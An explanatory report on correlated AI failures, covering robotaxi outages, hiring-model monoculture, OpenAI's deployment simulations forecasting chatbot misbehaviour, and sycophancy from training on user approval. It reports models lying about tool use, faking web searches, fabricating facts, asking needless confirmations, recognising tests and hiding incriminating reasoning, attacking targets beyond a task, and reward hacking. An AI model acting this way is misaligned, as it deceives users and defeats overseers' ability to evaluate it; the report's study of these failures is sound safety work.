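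The cause is still not officially known. Police called it a suspected system failure. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that a broken link between the cars and the company's servers was more likely than a fault in the driving software. 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese news site, states as fact that the cars lost contact with the cloud and were following a rule to stop where they were, but names no source. These accounts fit the recorded message but don't explain why the link would have failed. In May, Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, spoke only of "complexities that only emerge at larger scale", according to Baidu's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). By early September, the company had not disclosed the cause or what it had changed, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

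Chinese regulators responded by suspending new permits for driverless vehicles across the industry, according to The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026), which relies on unnamed people familiar with the matter. Companies could not add robotaxis, start test projects or enter new cities, but Baidu's competitors Pony AI and WeRide kept their existing services running. The regulators also told local governments to review their safety monitoring. Some cities gradually began issuing permits again after an industry-wide review ended in late June, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026).

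### How the two failures differ

The San Francisco failure started outside Waymo and built up over an afternoon, and people could have fixed most of it by answering faster. The Wuhan failure seems to have started inside Apollo Go's systems, with little warning. If the cars lost their connection, extra staff would not have helped, because they could not have reached the cars. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) notes that the San Francisco blackout also knocked out mobile networks, so the same could have happened there, but Waymo describes its problem as a backlog, not a loss of contact.

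In both cities, when a car's software could not determine how to proceed, the car stopped and waited, often in a lane open to traffic. This rule is sensible for one car on a quiet street, where it usually does no more than delay the driver behind, but it can block roads when hundreds of cars follow it. Testing cars one at a time would not reveal the problem, because each car does what its designers intended.

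The regulators drew very different conclusions. In May 2026, staff at the California Public Utilities Commission asked Waymo how it protects riders during major disruptions, and in August they approved its updated safety plan, which allowed it to carry passengers in more of the state. San Diego's transit agency had cited the blackout in objecting that stalled cars could block its trolley tracks. The staff ruled that this was not a valid ground for protest, because the DMV handles road safety and a separate proceeding covers broader policy. Waymo had already argued in that proceeding that the blackout raised no issue that needed new rules.

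China's freeze also applied to companies whose cars had kept running. That is easier to defend if the regulators suspected a weakness common to the industry, and what happened in San Francisco had given them reason to suspect one. But Baidu has not publicly explained its failure, so outsiders can't tell whether the other companies had the same weakness.

### Many employers, one model

Organisations that choose between people can also make the same mistakes if they buy the same model. Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 20% of qualified applicants. If their errors are independent, a qualified person who applies to all ten has about a one-in-ten-million chance of being rejected by all of them. If all ten use the same model in the same way, the chance is one in five. Each employer's error rate is the same in both cases, so none could detect the difference from its own records.

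Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that firms sharing a hiring algorithm can end up with worse staff overall, even if the algorithm is better than any of their own recruiters. In an invented example, two firms, in random order, each hire one of three candidates, only one of whom is strong. A recruiter ranks the strong candidate first 60% of the time, and the algorithm 70% of the time. When either is wrong, the strong candidate is equally likely to be ranked second or last.

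| What the firms use | Chance that a given firm hires the strong candidate | Chance that either firm does |
|---|---|---|
| Both use their own recruiters | 44% | 88% |
| Both use the algorithm | 42.5% | 85% |
| One uses the algorithm, the other a recruiter | 50.5% with the algorithm, 40.5% with the recruiter | 91% |

Each firm is better off using the algorithm, whatever its competitor does. Yet when both use it, both do worse than if they had kept their recruiters. The second firm no longer gets an independent opinion, so if the algorithm underrates the strong candidate, it does so for both firms. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that this can happen under fairly general assumptions about how rankings go wrong. Their theorem is about a model of hiring and doesn't show how often real labour markets meet those assumptions. In this example, the effect disappears if the algorithm is accurate enough.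 If it were 80% accurate and both firms used it, there would be a 90% chance that one of them hired the strong candidate.

Bommasani and colleagues (2022) compared how often every system failed the same person with how often this would happen if the systems failed independently. In their experiments on standard datasets, systems trained on the same data reliably failed the same people more often than independent systems would. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites the work as evidence that sharing a foundation model (a large general model that firms adapt to their own tasks) also makes exclusion worse, but Bommasani and colleagues' results on that point were mixed and depended on how they adapted the model.

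Buying from different developers may protect against simultaneous failures less than it seems. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, wrong answers chosen at random would match a third of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

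Copies of a single model are even more alike. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) had ten copies of a model bet on 50 questions and estimated that they were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. The estimate follows from the correlation of 0.68 between their errors, since 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.68) ≈ 1.4. Together, the ten copies were right 67.6% of the time, no better than one copy alone.

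Some of the other measurements are weaker than they look. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions. It defined each error as the forecast minus the outcome, and because the outcome is the same for every model, this raises the correlation. If half the events happened, two forecasters who knew nothing and guessed independently around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 points, would get a correlation of about 0.86. A high correlation is therefore poor evidence that the models share a bias. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) makes a more general version of this objection. Two models that succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones will agree more often than chance predicts, even if neither has influenced the other, so any claim that models agree "too much" depends on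 how much agreement one expects from independent models.

The reason the models agree makes little difference to a rejected applicant. It matters more to anyone who wants to fix the problem, because using a different model won't help if the same applicants are hard for every model to judge.

### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy for a failure like the one in Wuhan is a car that can get out of the way without a network. According to 凤凰网's commentary, a draft Chinese national standard would require the on-board system to handle the situation by itself if communication is unstable or remote assistance fails. Several American companies told Markey's office that their cars already pull over when they lose contact. The senator's report points out that this assumes the car can reach the roadside without guidance. An elevated road may have nowhere to pull over, and a car that cannot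 interpret the junction ahead may not be able to leave it safely.

Waymo can now mark an area as without power, so cars there send remote staff fewer questions about dark signals. In the queue example, cutting the questions to a tenth helped more than doubling the staff would have. But people then check fewer of the cars' decisions at intersections where other drivers are behaving unpredictably. Remote staff can also make mistakes. Markey's report cites a federal investigation of a case in which a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after remote staff gave it incorrect information.

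Keeping spare staff is simple but expensive. The example needs 17 people on an ordinary day and 91 in a blackout, so preparing for a blackout means paying more than five times as many people, most of whom would usually have nothing to do. A large operator can reduce the cost by pooling staff across cities, since agents who cover Phoenix can help during a blackout in San Francisco, but this stops working if both cities have trouble at once. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* reports that Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, wants the government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. Waymo has added a cheaper measure, an internal alert for a sudden rise in questions about dark signals. On 20 December, nearly an hour passed between the surge in questions and the suspension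 of service, so an earlier warning could have kept many cars out of the queue. The drawback is that false alarms would cancel rides unnecessarily.

Running different versions of the software in one fleet would limit how many cars a single bug could stop. It would not have helped in San Francisco, where every version would have sent its questions to the same people, or in Wuhan if the cause was a shared link. It also weakens the evidence for safety, because if two versions each drive half the miles without a failure, the upper limit on each one's failure rate is twice what it would be if one version had driven them all. Engineers would also have to maintain both versions. A fault in code the versions share could still affect every car, which is why recalls such as Waymo's over freeway construction zones can cover thousands of vehicles.

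Variety could have fewer drawbacks in decisions about people. *Monoculture Robust Learning* cites research showing that many tasks have several equally accurate models that disagree about individual cases, so employers could in principle use different ones without making more mistakes on average. Ordinary training often doesn't produce that variety unless developers aim for it. Variety also has a drawback for applicants. Peng and Garg (2024) found that a shared model can help people identify the employers who would accept them, although it makes outcomes more variable for those at high risk.

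Limiting where robotaxis operate reduces the damage from any system-wide failure, because cars cannot block a district they are not in. Apollo Go returned to Wuhan in August 2026 in only three districts, according to 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026), and FintecDaily describes them as suburban areas with simpler traffic. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that one Uber and Lyft driver proposed limiting self-driving cars to 5% of California's rideshare vehicles. Such a cap would apply every day, although the failures it is meant to prevent are rare. Waymo told the San Francisco hearing that its cars have 88% fewer serious-injury crashes in the city than human drivers. If that is right, replacing robotaxi trips with human-driven ones would cause more serious injuries on ordinary days.

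Koopman and Cummings would require operators of driverless cars to meet extra permit conditions once their fleets pass a certain size. Koopman wants proof that a company could cope with an earthquake, which might knock out the power, the mobile network and the roads to the depot at the same time. An operator could rehearse part of this by cutting a district's cars off from remote assistance at three in the morning and timing how long they take to get off the road.

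## Estimating how often a model will misbehave before release

A chatbot developer can estimate how often a new model will misbehave by replaying old conversations through it before release, a method called deployment simulation. OpenAI has published the forecasts it made this way and how far off they were.

### Why ordinary safety tests don't give a failure rate

Developers usually test a new model on prompts that earlier models handled badly, and failure rates on these prompts can be hundreds of times higher than in ordinary use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety report for the model it released in April, says GPT-5.5 gave unacceptable answers to 17.8% of such prompts about harassment. OpenAI estimated a rate of 0.056% for ordinary ChatGPT conversations, about 300 times lower. At three billion messages a day, a 17.8% rate would produce more than 500 million unacceptable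 replies and a 0.056% rate about 1.7 million, before any filters outside the model caught some of them.

Hard prompts are also less useful because their results often don't rise and fall with the real rate. GPT-5 and three later versions gave no unacceptable answers to the hard prompts about extremism, but in live use their rates of such answers were 0.1, 2.0, 0.8 and 4.6 per 100,000 replies, respectively. These figures come from *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a June 2026 paper by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI that describes the simulation method.

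Tests also cover only the faults that somebody thought of. GPT-5.1 had a fault that OpenAI named calculator hacking, in which the model used its web browser to do sums while behaving as though it had searched. Few testers would have written a prompt to look for that. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

### The five steps of a deployment simulation

1. **Sample.** OpenAI picks user messages at random from recent conversations and keeps each conversation up to that point.
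2. **Regenerate.** The new model writes the next reply in place of the old model's.
3. **Audit.** An automated system searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. **Estimate.** OpenAI adds anything important to its list, writes grading instructions for each item and freezes them. A language model applies the instructions to every reply, and the share it flags is the forecast.
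5. **Check.** After release, the same grader reads real conversations with the new model, and OpenAI compares the two rates.

Freezing the grader ensures that a gap between forecast and outcome can't come from a change in grading, but both numbers still share the grader's mistakes. If the grader misses half of all lies, the forecast could match the measured rate perfectly even though both are half the true rate.

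Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They covered the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason before they answer. For GPT-5.4, they forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were kinds of harmful content, such as hate or unsafe help with self-harm, and most of the other nine were kinds of dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a web search. For the earlier releases, they worked out afterwards what the method would have predicted.

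The researchers filed their GPT-5.4 forecasts publicly on 6 March 2026, before the release. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April, a day before they first looked at the outcomes. The main results use the April forecasts. Nobody could have adjusted these to fit the outcomes, but they came too late to inform the decision to release GPT-5.4.

### What the forecasts got right and wrong

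Hard prompts exist for nine of the 20 categories. Over three launches, the live rates in those nine changed by a factor of at least 1.5 13 times. The simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of the 13 cases (92%), and the hard prompts did so in seven (54%). For large changes in all the tracked categories, including those with no hard prompts, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time.

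The gap between 92% and 54% comes from five comparisons in which the methods disagreed, and the simulation was right in all five. But three of them concerned extremism, where the hard prompts could not detect any change and the simulation's forecasts probably rested on one or two flagged replies. Without extremism, the simulation was right in nine of ten comparisons and the hard prompts in seven. These figures also cover only large changes, and nobody knows before a release which rates will change that much. Across all 27 comparisons, the simulation was right in 20 and the hard prompts in 16.

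The forecasts of actual rates for GPT-5.4 varied a great deal in quality. These are some of the best and worst, per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, live | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Hate | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Harassment | 56 | 37 | 63 |
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
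| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple, which neither the previous rate nor any existing set of hard prompts could have shown. It also predicted that calculator hacking would fall to about a sixth of its previous rate, but the rate tripled. At three billion messages a day, the predicted rate would mean about 50,000 cases of calculator hacking a day, and the actual rate would mean more than a million.

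*Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (Williams et al., OpenAI, 2026) reports that its forecasts had a median error of a factor of 1.5 and a correlation of 0.91 with live rates on a logarithmic scale. The correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because some faults are always a hundred times more common than others, so almost any sensible forecast will get the order roughly right. For GPT-5.4, the paper's published figures give a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for repeating GPT-5.2's rates.

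They had predicted that the simulation would beat the assumption that nothing changes, but their formal test also found no support for this (p = 0.66). The simulation was closer in 11 of 20 categories. It was closer in eight of the 11 where the rate changed by at least 1.5 times, but in only three of the nine where the rate stayed about the same. The test scores each forecast by how unlikely the live count would be if the forecast were right, so errors about common faults affect the score most. The simulation's success with lying about tools and its failure with fabricated facts nearly cancelled out, and calculator hacking accounts for most of its remaining deficit.

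The simulation did better against the hard prompts (p = 0.047), but Williams and colleagues had corrected two data errors after seeing the outcomes, so they don't count this as confirmation. The forecasts they filed before the release did not clearly beat either alternative.

A developer could reasonably start from the old model's rates and use the simulation to look for large changes. But a large predicted change may be an artefact, as the predicted fall in calculator hacking was.

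### Where the errors came from

A forecast can fail because people ask the new model different things, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the conditions in which the model runs. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also simulated GPT-5.4 on its own live conversations. Because the model and conversations were the same as in real use, any remaining error had to come from the simulation. The simulation caused most of the largest errors. If it had reproduced real conditions perfectly, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21.

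OpenAI suspects that the problem came mainly from the software it used to run the model, which differed from the live service's and which it has since replaced. Tools are a more lasting problem. A web search that the old model ran in January may return different pages in March, and an agent that edits files needs those files as they were at the time. OpenAI also can't safely test an unreleased agent on live systems, because it might delete something.

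The researchers used another model to simulate the tools. For Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, this simulator could consult the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only versions of network services. The researchers then showed a language model judge a real and a simulated transcript and asked which was real. When the simulator had these resources, the judge mistook the simulated transcript for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, compared with 11.6% when it didn't.

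Changes in what people asked mattered less, at least between such similar models. But misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, partly because OpenAI changes its standing instructions between releases. Using only the most recent conversations would probably help. Removing personal details from conversations to protect privacy can also distort the results. OpenAI suspects that this caused false alarms about fabricated facts in its GPT-5.5 forecast, perhaps because a correct answer can look invented once the details behind it are gone.

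### What the simulation leaves out

The study covered only part of OpenAI's traffic. Williams and colleagues excluded:

- users who don't allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models
- Temporary Chats, which are one of ChatGPT's privacy options
- OpenAI employees and ChatGPT Enterprise customers
- Codex, except in the separate experiment with simulated tools
- the API, through which other companies build products on OpenAI's models
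- conversations with file attachments

The sample therefore excludes people who opt out of data sharing before asking about an illness, and everyone who talks to another firm's customer service assistant.

The method also simulates only one reply at a time. The earlier replies in each conversation come from the old model, and no user responds to the new model's reply. If a new model gradually draws a lonely user into longer and more intimate conversations, the simulation will barely detect it. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns. They forecast a rate of 10.6 per 100,000 for replies that encourage emotional reliance, but the observed rate was 32.1, one of their larger errors. The single-reply design may have contributed to this, although they attribute most large errors to the simulated conditions.

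Even a large audit can miss rare faults. After GPT-5.4's release, the researchers audited about 700,000 live replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, assuming they would notice any that appeared at least ten times. Their detection threshold was 0.003%, because a fault with that true rate would appear about 20 times on average and almost certainly at least ten times. They found nothing new, but at three billion messages a day, a fault just under that threshold could still occur almost 90,000 times a day. A sample of 200,000 replies, closer to what they had for each earlier model, would raise the threshold to 0.01%, or 300,000 cases a day.

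Known faults are easier to measure because the grader can check for them specifically. OpenAI puts the lower limit for measuring them at about one in 200,000 messages, which still amounts to 15,000 messages a day.

The assumption that an audit will notice any fault that appears ten times is also optimistic. The evidence for it is that the audit would have caught calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release, but that fault was fairly common. A less encouraging experiment tested the monitor that OpenAI uses for its staff's coding agents. When researchers removed the description of a known kind of serious misbehaviour from the monitor's instructions, it still flagged 95% of cases as at least moderately severe, but it gave the rating that mainly prompts human review to fewer than half of the cases.

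Williams and colleagues suggest finding rarer faults without enormous samples by oversampling the conversations most likely to go wrong and correcting for this afterwards. LASER, a sampling method from OpenAI, uses simple classifiers and reasoning models to pick out the conversations most worth checking. But no choice of old conversations will reveal a fault that depends on something only the new model can do.

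### Models that recognise a test

The simulation succeeded most clearly at resembling real use. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or a real user. It classified 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. Traditional tests were often recognizable by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file named "solution.py".

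Spotting a test when asked is different from noticing one unprompted, so the researchers also searched the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, for mentions of being tested. In tests designed to provoke scheming, GPT-5.2 mentioned that it might be in an alignment test 26.8% of the time, compared with 0.018% in real conversations and 0.007% in simulated ones.

A model can start to mention being tested more often even if developers don't train it on alignment tests. The training that improved the abilities of o3, an earlier model, included no alignment tests, but OpenAI found that o3's mentions of being tested rose from 2% to 20.6% in alignment tests over the course of that training.

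The advantage of simulation may be shrinking with newer models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation of Astra on 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI's staff. Astra's reasoning showed it was aware of being tested in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 0.76% in the original transcripts. Several models produced those transcripts, so part of the difference may be due to Astra rather than the simulation. OpenAI prefers to measure realism by how often a judge mistakes the simulated transcript for the real one, which happened 42.6% of the time.

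This matters because the simulation supported a favourable conclusion. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, such as using a credential without permission, and Sol received 73. OpenAI repeated the comparison without the tasks in which either model mentioned a test, and Astra still had 57% fewer serious flags. This is somewhat reassuring, but the repeat would not exclude tasks in which a model recognised a test without mentioning it. The same document reports that Astra has more control than Sol over its written reasoning, which the graders also rely on, and is less likely to put incriminating information in it.

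Apollo Research, a firm that tests models for deception, had three days to test a near-final version of Astra. The model voiced awareness that it was being tested in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long it reasoned. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence either way. Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. In exercises run by the UK's AI Security Institute, Astra attacked simulated targets outside the task in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't say whether internet access was allowed. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, but the institute could not tell how much this explained the attacks.

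### Repeating the test with public conversations

Outside researchers who want to check OpenAI's forecasts cannot see private conversations or the model's full reasoning, and they usually cannot use the model before its release. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested a partial substitute called WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users agreed to publication in return for free access to older ChatGPT models. Sheahan and Carroll had newer models write the final reply in about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared how often the models misbehaved with OpenAI's rates from live use.

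The old WildChat conversations gave better estimates than one might expect. Williams and colleagues found that, across GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, these estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent private conversations. Predictions from WildChat about which of two models would misbehave less were correct in 63.9% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-5.1's calculator hacking even appeared in the WildChat tests at roughly the live rate. Hiding the model's reasoning from the grader made the results only somewhat worse on average, although errors for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

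But about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and hardly any resembled the work of a modern agent. Errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of misbehaviour most connected to such work than for the other kinds.

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four developers, with GPT-5.4 as the judge. Their ranking closely matched one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates scenarios to provoke serious misbehaviour. They don't know whether this is because WildChat picks up serious risks or because Petri's overall scores mostly reflect everyday faults. They acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models.

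OpenAI ran all of these experiments, so they are not an independent replication. Anyone can now send WildChat prompts to a released model, but only its developer can check whether the resulting rates match those in live use. No other developer seems to have published such a comparison.

### Staged rollouts and A/B tests

A simulation can't show how people respond to a new model, so the next step is to give it to some of them. In a staged rollout, a developer releases a change to a small group first and then to more people if nothing goes wrong. In an A/B test, the developer assigns people at random to the old or the new version. A developer can do both at once, but a staged rollout mainly limits the damage, while random assignment makes a fair comparison possible.

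OpenAI has staged its recent launches, but the early users were not a random sample. Nearly 200 partners tried GPT-5.5 before its release, and OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to partners in a limited preview. Astra went first to a restricted group inside the company. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks and admits it is better at hiding* (2026) reports that selected organisations were next and paying ChatGPT users were to follow within days. Anthropic and Google also limit their most capable models for cybersecurity to vetted users, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*. Such groups are useful for finding faults, but the failure rates they see are weak evidence of how often a model will fail for a teenager using the free version.

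For an A/B test, software typically turns each account number into a random-looking number from 0 to 99 and gives the new version to, say, everyone who gets a 0. Each person then stays in the same group. Both groups use the service in the same weeks, so exam season or a big news story affects them equally. The comparison therefore avoids the week-to-week variation that makes simulations hard to check.

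The size of the group is a compromise between catching a fault quickly and exposing few people to it. By a standard calculation, an 80% chance of detecting that a fault has doubled from a rate p requires about 24/p messages in each group. If the share of traffic in the test group is s, the trial must last long enough that:

s × 3 billion × days ≥ 24 / p

For a fault that affects one message in 100,000, each group needs 2.4 million messages. A 1% share of ChatGPT produces 30 million messages a day, so it would in principle need less than two hours, and a 0.1% share would need less than a day. For a fault that affects one message in 100 million, a 1% share would need 80 days. Real trials take longer, because messages from the same person tend to go wrong together, and the calculation assumes a detector that recognises the fault.

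Developers need to decide in advance what would stop a release. If a team tracks 20 independent kinds of misbehaviour and stops whenever one passes the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, it has a 64% chance of stopping a harmless update. Requiring stronger evidence would reduce these false alarms, but the team would miss more real faults.

OpenAI does not appear to have published the size of its test groups or the rates of misbehavior that would stop a launch. It did pause internal use of a model built for long tasks after the model misbehaved, and it wrote new tests based on what had gone wrong. Astra had to pass alignment tests before staff could use it, and monitors can now alert people who have the power to halt its work. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 even though a simulation suggested that it would misbehave slightly more than GPT-5.4 in coding work, nearly always in minor ways.

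### Harms that a short trial misses

Two weeks of a 1% trial would cover 420 million ChatGPT messages. A fault that occurs once in a billion messages has about a one-in-three chance of appearing in that time, but after a full release it would happen three times a day.

Harms that develop slowly are even harder to estimate. A person who comes to rely on a chatbot over a year may seem satisfied for the first month. Even the check on GPT-5.4's forecasts used conversations from only the second and third weeks after release.

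Some effects appear only once nearly everyone has the new version, such as every employer rejecting the same qualified applicant because they all use the same model. Harm to people outside the conversation is also easy to miss, because the developer compares only users with other users.

Measurements can mislead when users enjoy a harmful change. A/B tests often rely on signs of satisfaction, such as positive ratings or how soon people return, and a model that flatters its users can score well on all of them, as an update to GPT-4o did.

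## Choosing and training one model's behaviour for everyone

OpenAI has to choose one starting behaviour for ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, who want different things. It learns what they want partly from their reactions, but it can consult only a tiny share of them, and hardly any of the people who don't use ChatGPT but are affected by it. A firm that sets up a chatbot for the 200 people in its insurance office can ask each of them how the chatbot should behave, and change it when they complain.

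### One default for people who disagree

A default is what a model does when nobody has told it otherwise. Suppose a chatbot's developer is deciding whether recipes should include calorie counts by default. Of every 100 users, 95 find the counts slightly useful, and five are recovering from an eating disorder and find them harmful. A vote would go 95 to 5 in favour. But if the counts are worth one point to each of the 95 and minus 50 to each of the five, the result is a net loss of 155 points. Neither a vote nor a thumbs-up button measures how much each person has at stake.

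Adding up the points doesn't always protect the minority either. If each of the five loses only ten points because of the counts, the total is 45 points in favour, even though those five are worse off. The same share of 1.2 billion users would be 60 million people.

The easy solution here is for the developer to leave out the counts and supply them on request. That works because asking takes the majority very little effort. It doesn't help when people disagree about what an honest or decent answer would be, for example about how bluntly to tell a believer that a conspiracy theory is false.

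### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, an OpenAI update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, changed the default behaviour for everyone at once and made the model markedly more sycophantic. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to please or agree with the user at the expense of truth or the user's interests. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Nearly everything known about the causes of the change comes from OpenAI's own accounts.

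OpenAI starts with a model that has learned to predict text and trains it on examples of good answers. OpenAI then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. One signal may measure correctness, another safety, and another whether users like the answer. The weight OpenAI gives each signal shapes how the model behaves.

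The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including fresher data, better use of memory and user feedback, and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Adding a reward signal can weaken an existing one without altering it, because the existing signal then makes up a smaller share of the total.

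Suppose a user writes that they are about to put their savings into a friend's restaurant. One possible answer is a warning that they could lose the money, with a suggestion to look at the accounts. Another is congratulations on their courage. Each answer is scored for quality and for approval, and its reward is the weighted average of the two scores.

| Answer | Quality | Approval | Reward with 20% weight on approval | Reward with 40% weight on approval |
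|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warns | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Congratulates | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

The second answer wins once the weight on approval passes one third, even though the quality signal still rates the warning higher. If that signal were bad at detecting flattery and gave the second answer 0.75 instead of 0.6, the switch would come at a weight of only 11%. A developer that cannot measure sycophancy well can therefore put the least weight on approval before the flattering answer wins.

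### Why the checks passed it

OpenAI's offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. They covered mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. None of the tests for release tracked sycophancy, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance.

The A/B test looked good too, since the few users who tried the model seemed to like it. But OpenAI judges these tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the new reward signal had trained the model to get favourable reactions of that kind.

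The best warning came from expert testers, some of whom said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. The testers had no measurements to support their impressions, which OpenAI had to weigh against good A/B results. It launched the model because users had responded well. OpenAI later described the decision as "the wrong call", but this was less obvious at the time, because a company that held back every model its testers found slightly odd would release very little.

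The correction was quick:

- **Thursday 24 April:** OpenAI began the rollout.
- **Friday 25 April:** It completed the rollout.
- **Saturday 26 and Sunday 27 April:** Staff watched early usage and feedback. By Sunday they could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night they changed its standing instructions to reduce the harm.
- **Monday 28 April:** OpenAI began a rollback, meaning a return to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

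ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. The rollout took about a day, so OpenAI had little chance to notice the problem before the new model reached all of them. Central control also helped, because one change to the instructions could reduce the flattery for everyone overnight, though it could not undo anything people had already done on the model's advice.

OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the model's sycophancy to too much attention to short-term feedback. The company later promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behaviour or personality problems block a launch even when A/B test results look good. It also planned an optional early testing phase for users and said it would announce even subtle updates.

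### What researchers have since found about training on approval

Meta ran a similar experiment on purpose. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained versions of a Llama model to win "Love" reactions, the heart emoji that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to a message. They kept the weights for helpfulness and safety fixed and varied the weight on Love. Then they randomly assigned users to the versions.

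| Weight on Love | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The "bye" column shows reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well without doing what its trainers wanted. Users often give Love reactions at the end of a pleasant conversation, so the model learned to say goodbye, sometimes repeatedly and for no reason. If Love reactions had been the only measure, the worst of the three versions would have ranked first.

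Users also put a heart on only about one message in 1,000, so the 28% increase means 128 hearts per 100,000 messages instead of 100. These hearts come disproportionately from certain kinds of conversation, such as bonding with the AI. The model that Meta trained to predict hearts was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, so using its predictions as a reward can't do much to limit sycophancy, though Han and colleagues didn't measure sycophancy directly.

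Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how a small bias in the reward grows during training. In the standard theory, the probability of each answer after training is proportional to:

original probability × e^(β × reward)

Here β measures how hard the training pushes towards high rewards. In the restaurant example with a 40% weight on approval, the flattering answer's reward is only 0.04 higher than the warning's. If the model originally gave the flattering answer 10% of the time and the warning 90%, training with β = 50 raises the flattering answer's share to 45%, and β = 100 raises it to 86%.

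Shapira and colleagues proved that training makes a model more sycophantic exactly when, among the original model's answers, agreeing with a false belief is positively correlated with e^(β × reward), where β is how strongly training favours high-reward answers. When β is small, a developer can predict the effect by comparing the average rewards for agreeing and correcting. When β is large, a few agreeing answers with extremely high rewards can make the model more sycophantic even if corrections get higher rewards on average, so a developer who checks only the averages could miss the problem.

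The same formula also works against minorities, because it exaggerates the majority's preference. If 60% of raters prefer blunt answers and 40% prefer gentle ones, the usual way of turning such comparisons into rewards gives the blunt answer an advantage of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. At β = 10, a model that started out giving each kind half the time would be blunt 98% of the time after training.

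Shapira and colleagues propose penalising agreement just enough to stop sycophancy rising above its level in the original model. The trainer still needs a way to recognise when a user's belief is false, and the penalty does not reduce sycophancy already present in the original model.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) followed three small open models through each stage of training and scored them on three tests of sycophancy. Before preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterwards. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

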